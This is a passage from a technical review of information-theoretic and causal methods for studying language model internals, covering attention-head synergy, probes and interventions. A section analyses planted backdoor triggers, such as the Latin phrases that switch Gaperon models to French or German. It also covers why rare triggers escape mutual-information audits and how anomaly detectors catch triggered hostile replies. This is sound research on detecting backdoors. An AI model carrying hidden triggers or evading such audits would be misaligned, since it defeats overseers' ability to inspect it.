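In the last row, redundancy and synergy cancel. Rosas and colleagues warn that an O-information of zero can mean either that the two balance or that there is no dependence beyond that within separate pairs. O-information needs far fewer terms than the full decomposition, but one of them is still the joint entropy of every variable in the group.

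### A synergistic core in language models

Several studies from 2026 apply these ideas to attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer of a transformer. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, gave open models prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to imaginative writing. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt. At every token, the researchers reduced each head's output from a long list of numbers to a single number, its length (the square root of the sum of the squares).

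They then took the heads two at a time and measured how well the pair's current lengths predicted the pair's lengths at the next token. An extension of partial information decomposition splits this prediction into 16 parts, according to how the pair holds the information before and after the step. They used two of the parts, information that stays synergistic and information that stays redundant. For each head, they averaged each part over all the pairs that included it, then ranked the heads from most redundant to most synergistic.

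Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The researchers found this pattern in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they measured larger blocks called experts instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

The researchers also found that disabling heads starting with the most synergistic changed the model's next-token probabilities more than disabling them in random order. Adding noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on competition mathematics more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads lowered them least. Training only the more synergistic half of the heads with reinforcement learning improved mathematics scores more than training a random half or the more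 redundant half, but supervised training showed no such difference.

This is good evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but weaker evidence that they matter because of synergy. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, where damage might do more harm for other reasons. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

The study also doesn't measure dependence on the prompt. It relates the heads' activity at one token to their activity at the next, and uses prompts only to produce that activity. Using only the length of a head's output loses information too, because the output could point one way for French prompts and the opposite way for English ones but have the same length. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything a head encodes.

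Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same reduction to lengths and the same pairwise method, mainly on Qwen3, and also found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers. When they measured only the multilayer perceptron, the other main component of each layer, synergy changed more gradually with depth and grew towards the later intermediate layers. The location of the "core" therefore depends partly on which components researchers measure.

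Another of their experiments tests dependence on several inputs more directly. They gave the model four-word sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA ("cat dog dog cat"). If the words are chosen at random, no single word gives any information about the pattern, which depends only on which words match. The researchers trained linear probes to identify the pattern from what each layer adds to the hidden state, then tested them on sequences made from entirely different words. The probes did best in the middle layers, where individual words were harder to identify. These layers had evidently converted a relationship between several tokens into a form that a linear probe could use.

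### Redundant triples in early layers

In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) ran GPT-2 and BERT on 500 school mathematics problems and recorded which tokens each head in the first layer attended to most. He then computed the mutual information for pairs of heads and the interaction information for triples. The interaction information was negative for every triple, which he interprets as redundancy. He reports the same for a small Llama model.

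The values look like a sampling artefact instead. Nearly all the pairs in BERT shared 6.215 nats, which is the natural logarithm of 500. The plug-in estimate gives this value when all 500 recorded states are different, so the heads probably had a different attention pattern for every problem. Bouchaffra's GPT-2 example, a triple with a value of −5.403, also fits this explanation if two of the heads had 500 different patterns and the third had somewhat fewer.

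The sign is also a problem, because the paper's general formula gives a positive value for three identical heads. Negative values therefore indicate redundancy only if the sign is reversed, as it is in the paper's formula for pairs.

Bouchaffra also removed the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest importance scores. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 when he removed heads at random. The importance scores may be useful for shrinking models, but they use only single heads and pairs, so this result doesn't support the claim about triples.

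### Why pairs can't settle the question

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026), Riedl and Rosas review claims that AI systems are more than the sum of their parts. They accept the main findings of the January study of attention heads, which Rosas co-wrote, but note that its synergy values reflect only pairs of heads, because a full decomposition becomes intractable at six or more variables. They add that the theory doesn't determine which parts, target, time step or redundancy measure to use, so researchers should justify their choices and test alternatives.

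It is unclear which redundancy measure the January study used. Its methods section gives I_min, but Riedl and Rosas describe the measure as the minimum mutual information, which is the smaller of I(S;X₁) and I(S;X₂). Either measure can give a positive synergy for heads that don't interact. Suppose each head's current state gives 1 bit about its own next state and nothing about the other head's. This case has the same structure as the French and polite pair, and an ordinary decomposition with either measure gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The January study's 16-part decomposition is more detailed, but some of its synergy may arise in the same way.

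An analysis limited to pairs can miss dependence among three units, even with a better redundancy measure. Three fair binary units with fixed parity have the same probability table for every pair as three independent fair units, so no calculation from those tables can distinguish the two cases. Tracking pairs over time has the same limitation. Suppose three heads, A, B and C, each have a state of 0 or 1. At each token, A's next state is A ⊕ B ⊕ C, while B and C take fresh random values. The three heads together determine A's next state, but no pair gives any information about its own future, so a pairwise analysis would find neither synergy nor redundancy.

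How much dependence of this kind a real system contains has to be measured, and it can vary with the stimulus. Rosas and colleagues cite research on the retina suggesting that pairwise interactions are enough to describe how neurons respond to simple stimuli, but that describing responses to natural images requires interactions among larger groups.

One test covers groups of every size without requiring a definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas describe a version for predicting a system's future, and for a stimulus it becomes

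I(S;X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ I(S;Xⱼ).

Synergy can be detected by taking the information the units carry together and subtracting the sum of what each carries separately. If the difference is positive, some synergy must be present. When a one-bit stimulus is encoded only in the parity of ten units, the difference is 1 bit. But every extra copy of the same information lowers it, and ten copies of a one-bit stimulus give −9 bits. In a layer with many overlapping units, a negative value is likely even if some of them carry synergistic information.

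## Does it catch dependence that shows only on rare inputs?

Mutual information is an average over the input distribution, so an input that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to it, however strongly the network responds.

### A flag that one prompt in a million turns on

Suppose one unit in a language model works as a hidden flag. It outputs 1 if the prompt contains a trigger, a rare pattern that switches the model to a different behaviour, and 0 otherwise. One prompt in a million contains the trigger. There is no noise, so the mutual information between the prompt and the flag is the flag's entropy:

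I(S;X) = 10⁻⁶ log₂ 10⁶ + (1 − 10⁻⁶) log₂ [1/(1 − 10⁻⁶)] ≈ 0.00002 bits.

When the flag is on, it gives 19.9 bits of information, because it marks a one-in-a-million event. But this happens so rarely that it adds only 0.00002 bits to the average. The rest of the time the flag is off, as expected, and gives about 0.000001 bits.

Even a much larger response would barely raise the mutual information. If the trigger made a group of units store 300 bits of the prompt, and those units stayed at zero for every other prompt, the mutual information would be only 0.0003 bits.

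Estimating such small values from random prompts is impractical. A sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of containing the trigger. In the other 99% of cases the flag never changes, so the plug-in estimate is zero and a permutation test detects no dependence. If the trigger appears once, the estimate is 0.0015 bits, about 70 times too high. A researcher would need three million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

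If half of the prompts contained the trigger, the same flag would carry 1 bit, even though the network hadn't changed. A researcher who suspects a particular trigger can correct for its rarity by dividing the mutual information by the trigger's entropy. For the flag this ratio is 1, meaning it carries all the information about whether the trigger is present. But this correction doesn't help find a trigger that nobody suspects.

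### Measures from computer security

Researchers who study information leaks face a similar problem. A program processes a secret and produces an output that an attacker can observe. The output may reveal little about the secret on average but occasionally give it away.

One remedy is channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any input distribution can produce. The flag's capacity is 1 bit. For any deterministic system, capacity is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, because some input distribution makes them all equally likely.

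Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gave an example in which mutual information is a very poor measure of the risk that an attacker guesses a secret. The secret is a 64-bit number, with all values equally likely. Program A outputs the whole number if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise outputs 1. Program B always outputs the last nine bits. Program A leaks 8.17 bits of mutual information and program B leaks 9, so B is slightly worse by this measure. But an attacker who sees A's output can guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight, compared with one time in 2⁵⁵ (about 36 quadrillion) for B's output.

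Smith proposed using the logarithm of the factor by which the output raises an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. This measure gives about 61 bits for program A and 9 for program B.

Another of his examples, a password checker, closely resembles the flag. The program reports whether the secret password matches one particular guess. With a million equally likely passwords, the report doubles the chance of naming the password, from one in a million to two in a million. The leak is therefore 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0.00002 bits.

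However, Smith's measure depends on what the attacker wants to guess. If the secret is only whether a prompt contains the trigger, always guessing "no" is right 999,999 times in a million. Seeing the flag barely improves on that, so the leak is about 0.000001 bits, even less than the mutual information.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, avoid this by taking the maximum over everything an observer might want to guess about the input. They call the result maximal leakage and prove that it has a simple formula:

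L(S→X) = log₂ Σₓ maxₛ p(x|s)

Maximal leakage is the logarithm of a sum over internal states. Each state x contributes the highest probability of x given any one input, among inputs that occur with non-zero probability. Some prompt always turns the flag on and another always leaves it off, so both states contribute 1, the sum is 2, and the maximal leakage is 1 bit.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 prompts include one | Mutual information (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) |
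|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | practically certain | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.011 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.00002 | 1 |

Issa and colleagues also prove that maximal leakage is at least as large as mutual information and is zero only if S and X are independent. It can exceed capacity, as it does for the unit that misreads a coin flip one time in ten. That unit has a capacity of 0.53 bits, but its maximal leakage is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits, because seeing the unit's state raises the chance of guessing a fair flip from 0.5 to 0.9.

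### What a worst-case measure gives up

Maximal leakage ignores how often each input occurs, so it can't distinguish a rare dependence from a common one. Any noiseless unit that takes two values scores 1 bit, whether it responds to a secret phrase or to every French prompt. Smith noticed a similar problem with his own measure, which gives 1 bit both for testing whether a secret number equals a guess and for testing whether it is at least as large as a well-chosen guess. Repeated size tests find the number quickly by halving the range each time, but repeated equality tests rule out only one number at a time.

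The full bit may also be less alarming than it sounds. To prove their formula, Issa and colleagues construct the feature that the observer gains most from guessing. They randomly split every common input into pieces as rare as the rarest input. For the flag, this turns the prompts without a trigger into 999,999 equally likely pieces, which recreates the password example. The 1 bit of leakage then means that seeing the flag doubles the observer's chance of guessing correctly, from one in a million to two in a million.

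Maximal leakage saturates for a whole hidden state, just as mutual information does. If every possible prompt leads to a different state, maximal leakage equals the logarithm of the number of possible prompts, whatever the model has learned.

Maximal leakage is also impossible to estimate reliably from samples alone. The flag's maximal leakage jumps from 0 to 1 bit as soon as the trigger's probability rises above zero, and nobody can tell from a sample whether a trigger is impossible or just extremely rare. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows without limit as the probability of the rarest input approaches zero. They recommend building systems simple enough to analyse mathematically, but someone who has to assess an existing language model can't do that.

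### A Latin phrase that switches the language

Some real language models contain a trigger of this kind. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a family of English–French models and the harmless triggers they planted in its pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. One phrase of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. In the largest model, with 24 billion parameters, the French trigger worked 99.3% of the time. Triggers made up only one in two million of that model's training tokens, if the percentage the paper gives for them is taken literally. Ordinary users would hardly ever type these phrases, so a random sample of their prompts would almost certainly miss them.

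In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the trigger's effects inside Gaperon models of three sizes. They compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. They copied activations from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one to see which activations made the target language more likely. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

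They then ranked the attention heads twice, once by their effect on the trigger and once by their effect on ordinary language choice, such as continuing a French text in French. Three to six of the top ten heads appeared in both rankings, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over components that the models already use for language. The evidence is weaker for French than for German, because disabling the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German text but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is a default for models trained on so much of it.

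In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced how the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter model processes the French trigger. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French as French at every layer, but for triggered prompts they classified most of the states in the middle and late layers as English, and switched to French only at the very end.

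The model's internal states did carry information about the trigger. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the last position's state in any single layer with one from a run without an intact trigger, the switch to French almost disappeared. The last layer's multilayer perceptron accounted for about 63% of the trigger's effect on the output.

The probes were not exactly wrong, because a triggered prompt is English text with some Latin at the end and contains no French. A probe trained on French and English sentences may recognise the language of the text so far, rather than the language the model is about to write. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction. But they found that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so the signal has no stable direction to be orthogonal to in those layers. Anyone who searched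 those layers for French-like states would still miss the trigger.

### Do the studies agree?

The two studies agree that the trigger information forms early, since layers 3 to 7 lie roughly 10% to 20% of the way through the model. They seem to conflict about what happens next, because one finds that the trigger uses ordinary language components and the other finds that the trigger's signal doesn't look like language.

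Both can be true of different layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues single out for French are in layers 27 and 30, while the probes detected the signal least well in layers 17 to 26. The signal could therefore pass through the middle layers in a separate form and reach the ordinary language components near the end. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) combines the results in much the same way.

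Kulumba and colleagues found no component between layers 8 and 30 that reliably strengthened the signal, but Lasnier and colleagues found clear effects from the heads in layers 27 and 30. The discrepancy may arise because Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise, while Lasnier and colleagues replaced it with fake Latin phrases. The same five researchers wrote all three papers about the same family of models, so independent tests on other triggers would be valuable.

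*LLM Forensics* also shows how much the choice of inputs matters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features chosen from many thousands. They then used the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector with no misses or false alarms, to measure how well single features separated triggered prompts from others. When triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the autoencoders' training data, the best French feature at layer 26 scored 0.30. When they made up about 1%, the best score was 0.96, even though the language model was the same.

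Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data without any triggers, to imitate an auditor who suspects there is a trigger but doesn't know what it is. At layer 15, the best feature for the French trigger still scored 0.82. However, the researchers identified this feature by scoring all the candidates on triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have. They conclude that tracing how a trigger leads to behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

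### Checking inputs as they arrive

Another approach checks each input when a user sends it, so nobody has to guess the trigger in advance. Most general detectors of this kind collect statistics of the hidden states on a set of normal inputs, then flag new inputs whose hidden states look unusual.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared four such detectors with a different method. Functional attribution tests whether a model processes a new input in the same way as inputs that the researcher trusts:

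1. Change the model's weights slightly at random, many times, staying close to their trained values.
2. After each change, record the model's prediction error on every trusted input.
3. Record its error on the new input too, treating the original model's own output as the correct answer.
4. Calculate how closely the errors on the new input rise and fall with those on the trusted inputs. A low correlation suggests that the model is processing the new input in an unusual way.

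The researchers trained versions of Gemma 2, a small open language model, to give a hostile reply when given a trigger. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The table gives the probability that each detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5.

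| Detector | Simple trigger | Contextual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average normal state (Mahalanobis) | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Improved version of the same distance (Mahalanobis++) | 0.953 | 0.581 |
| Topological features of the states (TED) | 0.972 | 0.761 |
| Error in reconstructing the state (autoencoder) | 0.956 | 0.454 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 |

All the methods work well for the simple trigger, but only functional attribution works well for the contextual one. This is probably because a software engineer's biography is ordinary text, so the states it produces are not unusual, even though the model's response is unusual. However, functional attribution needs much more computation than the other detectors, and a set of inputs that the model is known to process normally.

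These scores don't account for how rare the trigger is. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that a user could set the alarm threshold so that, for example, 5% of trusted inputs would exceed it. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger, that threshold would produce about 50,000 false alarms for every real one. They propose using a detector that needs little computation to select suspicious inputs, then checking those with functional attribution. This would reduce the total computation, but someone would still have to investigate the remaining alarms.

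### Choosing test inputs

Anyone measuring a deployed model must choose test inputs without knowing what its users will send. A sample of past prompts suits measuring typical dependence, but it gives only a weak guarantee about rare cases. If none of 10,000 random prompts causes a particular response, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts cause it. At a million prompts a day, the response could still occur about 300 times daily.

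*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly notes that tests before release often use orders of magnitude fewer queries than the model will later receive. It introduces a method for forecasting the risk at the larger scale from a small sample. Such forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. But an attacker who knows a trigger can use it at any time, so the trigger's frequency in past prompts is a poor guide to its frequency in future ones.

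Another option is to make rare events easier to reach. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of extreme responses, such as very long or repetitive ones, under a stated distribution of prompts. The method works through increasingly extreme levels, each with a one-in-ten probability given the previous level, so six levels reach a one-in-a-million event. This suits behaviour that comes in degrees, because a fairly long response is a step towards a very long one. A trigger that is either present or absent may have no such intermediate steps.

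Random search is also unlikely to find a trigger. Gaperon's three-word French trigger works at least 96% of the time in five of its six possible word orders, and 70% of the time when the order is fully reversed. But a list of 100,000 words yields 10¹⁵ three-word phrases, and only six of them contain all three trigger words.

It is better to choose the inputs deliberately. A researcher can list the kinds of input that might plausibly change the model's behaviour, such as languages, dates, file formats, tags and users' occupations, and include equal numbers of each. If there are 1,000 kinds and one contains the trigger, about ten of 10,000 test prompts will turn the flag on. The overall mutual information is still only 0.011 bits, so the researcher should also report each kind separately. For the kind with the trigger, the flag gives log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of specific information, the quantity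 Williams and Beer used to define redundancy.

Each kind of input needs more than one example. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a query without changing its meaning can change the probability of a harmful output. The researchers generated 25 rewrites of harmful queries and found that an estimate for a single query was not a good guide to the model's behaviour, but estimates over many queries could accurately approximate the risk on new ones.

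A balanced test set does not represent ordinary use, so its results should not replace those from a random sample. The random sample shows how much the states depend on typical inputs, and the balanced set can reveal dependence that is hard to detect among typical inputs. A trigger missing from both sets will go undetected. Once the model is in use, its operator can add new kinds of prompt to the test set as they appear and repeat the measurements, but a trigger that nobody has thought of may first show up when someone uses it.

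## Does information in a hidden state mean that the model uses it?

Mutual information between the input and a hidden state shows that the state depends on the input, but not that anything later in the model depends on the state. Suppose a unit copies a one-bit stimulus perfectly, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The unit carries the full bit, yet deleting it would not change the model's output.

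A unit can also respond to a feature without carrying any information about it. The parity unit described earlier, for French and polite prompts, has 0 bits of mutual information with politeness, yet changing only a prompt's politeness always flips the unit's value.

The formula uses only how often values occur together, so it can't separate cause from effect. Mutual information is also symmetric, as Maltba and colleagues remark. In the simulated neuron, the noise drives the membrane potential and not the reverse, but we know this only from the model's equations.

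Probes have the same limitation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the "probe causality problem". A probe for parts of speech may have learned to detect how common a word is, or later layers may not use part of speech at all. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a parallel in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. The same question applies to tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitors, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026).

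### Information that also predicts behaviour

In 2017, Panzeri and colleagues argued that neuroscientists should look for intersection information, the part of a neuron's information about the stimulus that also informs the animal's behaviour. Pica and colleagues proposed a measure of it the same year. It is the smaller of two quantities, the redundant information that the response X and the animal's choice C carry about the stimulus S, and the redundant information that S and X carry about C. It can't exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables.

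Suppose a group of neurons carries 1 bit about whether a tone is high or low, and another, unrelated bit that predicts whether the animal will turn left or right. The intersection information is zero because the animal's choice doesn't depend on the tone.

This measure still relies on observation alone. Suppose a unit with no outgoing weights copies a coin flip, and the model's output follows the same flip through other units. Then S, X and C always agree, so the intersection information is 1 bit, although the model doesn't use the unit.

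Intersection information also reaches its maximum in a noiseless language model. If every prompt leads to a different state and the model always picks the most likely next token, it equals the entropy of the chosen token, whichever layer is measured.

### Driving a layer with random states

Intervening on a model can settle whether it uses the information in a hidden state, which observation alone can't do. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing et al., 2013) measures the strength of a connection by cutting it and feeding the receiving end random values, drawn from the same distribution as the original signal but independently of everything else. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution before the cut and the one after it.

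If a variable has only one cause, this strength equals the mutual information between the variable and its cause. Cutting the parity unit's connection from politeness makes its output random for every prompt, whereas before the prompt determined it. The strength is therefore 1 bit, even though the mutual information between politeness and the output is zero. A unit with no outgoing weights has no connection to cut, so its influence on the next layer is zero.

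Effective information goes further and replaces the natural frequencies too. Neuroscientists introduced it to measure how strongly one part of a brain influences another. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, applied it to neural networks. They set every unit in a layer to an independent random value, with all values equally likely, and computed the mutual information with the next layer:

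EI = I(L₁;L₂), with L₁ set at random.

Neuroscientists present a random stimulus, and a researcher can similarly set the states of a layer inside the network at random. Because the researcher chose those states at random, any information about them in the next layer must have come through the connections. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) compares this idea to channel capacity, because the result depends on which interventions the researcher chooses.

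The networks have no noise, so Marrow and colleagues sorted the activations into bins. For a single connection into a tanh unit, effective information rose with the weight up to about 1.31 and then fell, much as Saxe and colleagues had found with ordinary inputs. Changing the number of bins between 8, 16, 32 and 64 changed the height of the curve but not its shape.

Marrow and colleagues then tracked effective information while training small networks to classify flowers and handwritten digits. It changed most while the prediction error was falling fastest, and was roughly flat once the networks began to overfit. The digit networks had only 25 inputs and two hidden layers of six units. Each measurement on them used ten million random samples, and wider layers may need many more.

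Effective information has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a dataset. The flag that one prompt in a million turns on carries only 0.00002 bits on ordinary prompts. But if a unit in the next layer copies the flag, setting the flag at random shows an influence of 1 bit.

The drawback is that random states may never occur in practice. Suppose one unit is active for French prompts, another for German prompts, and a unit in the next layer is active only when both are. If every prompt is in a single language, the unit in the next layer never turns on. Random states activate both language units a quarter of the time, so the effective information is 0.81 bits, even though no prompt can produce this influence. Cutting a connection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If English, French and German prompts are equally common, the connection from the French unit still has a strength of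 0.20 bits, because the random signal is sometimes "French" when the prompt is German.

Independent random values also need a range, and many activations have no upper limit. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, instead used Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations it replaced, which keeps the noise closer to normal activity. They studied models that process images and text, replacing the output of one attention head at a time and measuring how much the direction of the layer's output changed. The score is based on an angle and can't be read as bits.

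### Removing a property

Instead of randomising a state, a researcher can remove one property from it and see whether the model does worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties to predict words:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Delete the directions the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until it does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
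4. Pass the remaining states to BERT's output layer and measure how well it predicts words.

The control was to delete the same number of random directions. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
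|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (dependency label) | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. Probes detected them well above chance, but removing them did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. This result covers only the last step of the model, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may use the boundaries. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

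Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties. This is less convincing, because some properties are much easier to guess than others. The named-entity probe's 93.5% accuracy, for example, is only 7 points better than guessing. If we subtract the guessing rate from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the drop in word prediction is 0.77, but six properties are too few to establish whether accuracy and importance are related.

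### Removing too much or too little

BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, and removing information about dependency labels from them meant deleting 738 directions. Deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage, so most of the damage had little to do with grammar.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment with more precise methods. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average state of all other words to the average state of words with that label. LEACE also deletes one direction per label, and it provably removes everything a linear probe could use.

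With the original method, removing dependency labels reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but random removal reduced it further, to 4.7%. With LEACE, removing the labels reduced accuracy only to 86.8%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 93.7%. Removing fine part-of-speech categories with LEACE reduced accuracy to 71.0%. BERT's output layer therefore seems to use both properties, but dependency labels matter far less than the original method suggested.

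Many researchers delete only the direction that a probe found, which can leave information about the feature behind. Jiang (2026) illustrates this in *Refit the Probe* with two units that both copy a feature. Suppose the probe uses the first copy and the researcher deletes it. If the model also uses the first copy, its performance collapses, but if it uses the second, nothing changes. In both cases a new probe can still recover the feature from the remaining copy, so neither result shows whether the model needs the feature.

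Jiang trained small networks on several tasks, including tracking whether the number of ones in a string so far was odd or even. Deleting the probe's direction hardly affected the networks' accuracy on this task, but a new probe did as well as the original. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done, in five network designs on this task and a similar one. In nine of the ten combinations, the network lost 78% to 98% of its accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced this accuracy by at most 4%, so the objection to the BERT experiment doesn't apply here.

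Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained language models on the odd-or-even task. They lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance when the odd-or-even property was deleted, compared with 2% and 1% when random directions were deleted. Most deletions of the property were incomplete, so the models may depend on it even more. But the property was the answer to the task, which a successful model has to compute somewhere. The experiment therefore shows that deleting one direction can wrongly make a property look unused, not that models use most of what probes can find.

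*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) encountered this problem with a signal for whether a statement is true. The model's behaviour did not change after the researchers removed the probe's direction, but they drew no conclusion from this because the signal remained highly decodable at one layer.

The same caution applies to *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), a study of two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could estimate how deeply the brackets were nested (correlation 0.67), but deleting the directions the probes used had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking attention to a random position. The models clearly need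 this attention link, but they may also use depth, since other interventions in the study suggest that depth and distance help determine where the attention goes.

### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe for truthfulness in the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden states into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how strongly a small change in each one would affect the model's answer. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common.

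Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Some of this difference results from the design, because the shared features had already scored high for their effect on the answer.

Ranking features by direction also ignores how active they are, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of the answers, more than removing the 16 shared features did. This selection didn't use the model's answers. The probe was therefore a better guide to what the model used than one would conclude from its weights alone.

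In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. It didn't make the model honest. The features affect which word the model outputs, but these results don't show that they represent its judgement of the facts.

### Pushing states in a probe's direction

Steering adds a chosen direction to a hidden state to push the model towards some behaviour. If a probe finds the direction the model uses for a concept, adding that direction should change the output.

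The best direction for detecting a feature may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose unit 1 contains a feature plus some noise, and unit 2 contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels the noise. But moving the state along the probe's direction changes both units, while the feature affects only unit 1. The difference between the average states with and without the feature involves only unit 1, so moving the state along that difference leaves unit 2 unchanged.

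Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between a noise-cancelling probe and the difference of averages, using three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For a fair comparison, they scaled each steering push to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

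The best probes scored a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of averages. For steering truthfulness, the difference of averages worked better, and the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of its effect. For steering sentiment, the two were about equally effective. These directions therefore had some effect on the model, but probe accuracy was a poor guide to how well they steered it.

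The layer also matters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer from 0 to 25, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. A better predictor was how often the correct token ranked first when the model's own output layer was applied to its intermediate states. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the best score on this test had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, depending on the model. Many concepts scored near zero on both measures, which inflates the correlation. Among concepts that scored above 10% on the test, it was about 0.5 in two smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 in three others.

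In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech models, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering at that layer depended on the setup. It was 0.004 for speakers' gender in one model and 0.64 for their age in another.

If steering a hidden state doesn't change the output, the model may still use the information, since later layers can only work with what earlier layers pass on. They may also undo the steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer changed the probe's reading there, but the change faded within a few layers and the model behaved as before. Steering across a range of layers did affect the output.

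### Swapping states between inputs

Replacing a state with one from another input, as Kulumba and colleagues did with the French trigger, avoids creating an artificial state. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used such swaps on image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the parts of the state that corresponded to the objects, but swapping those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, these swaps did change the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count.

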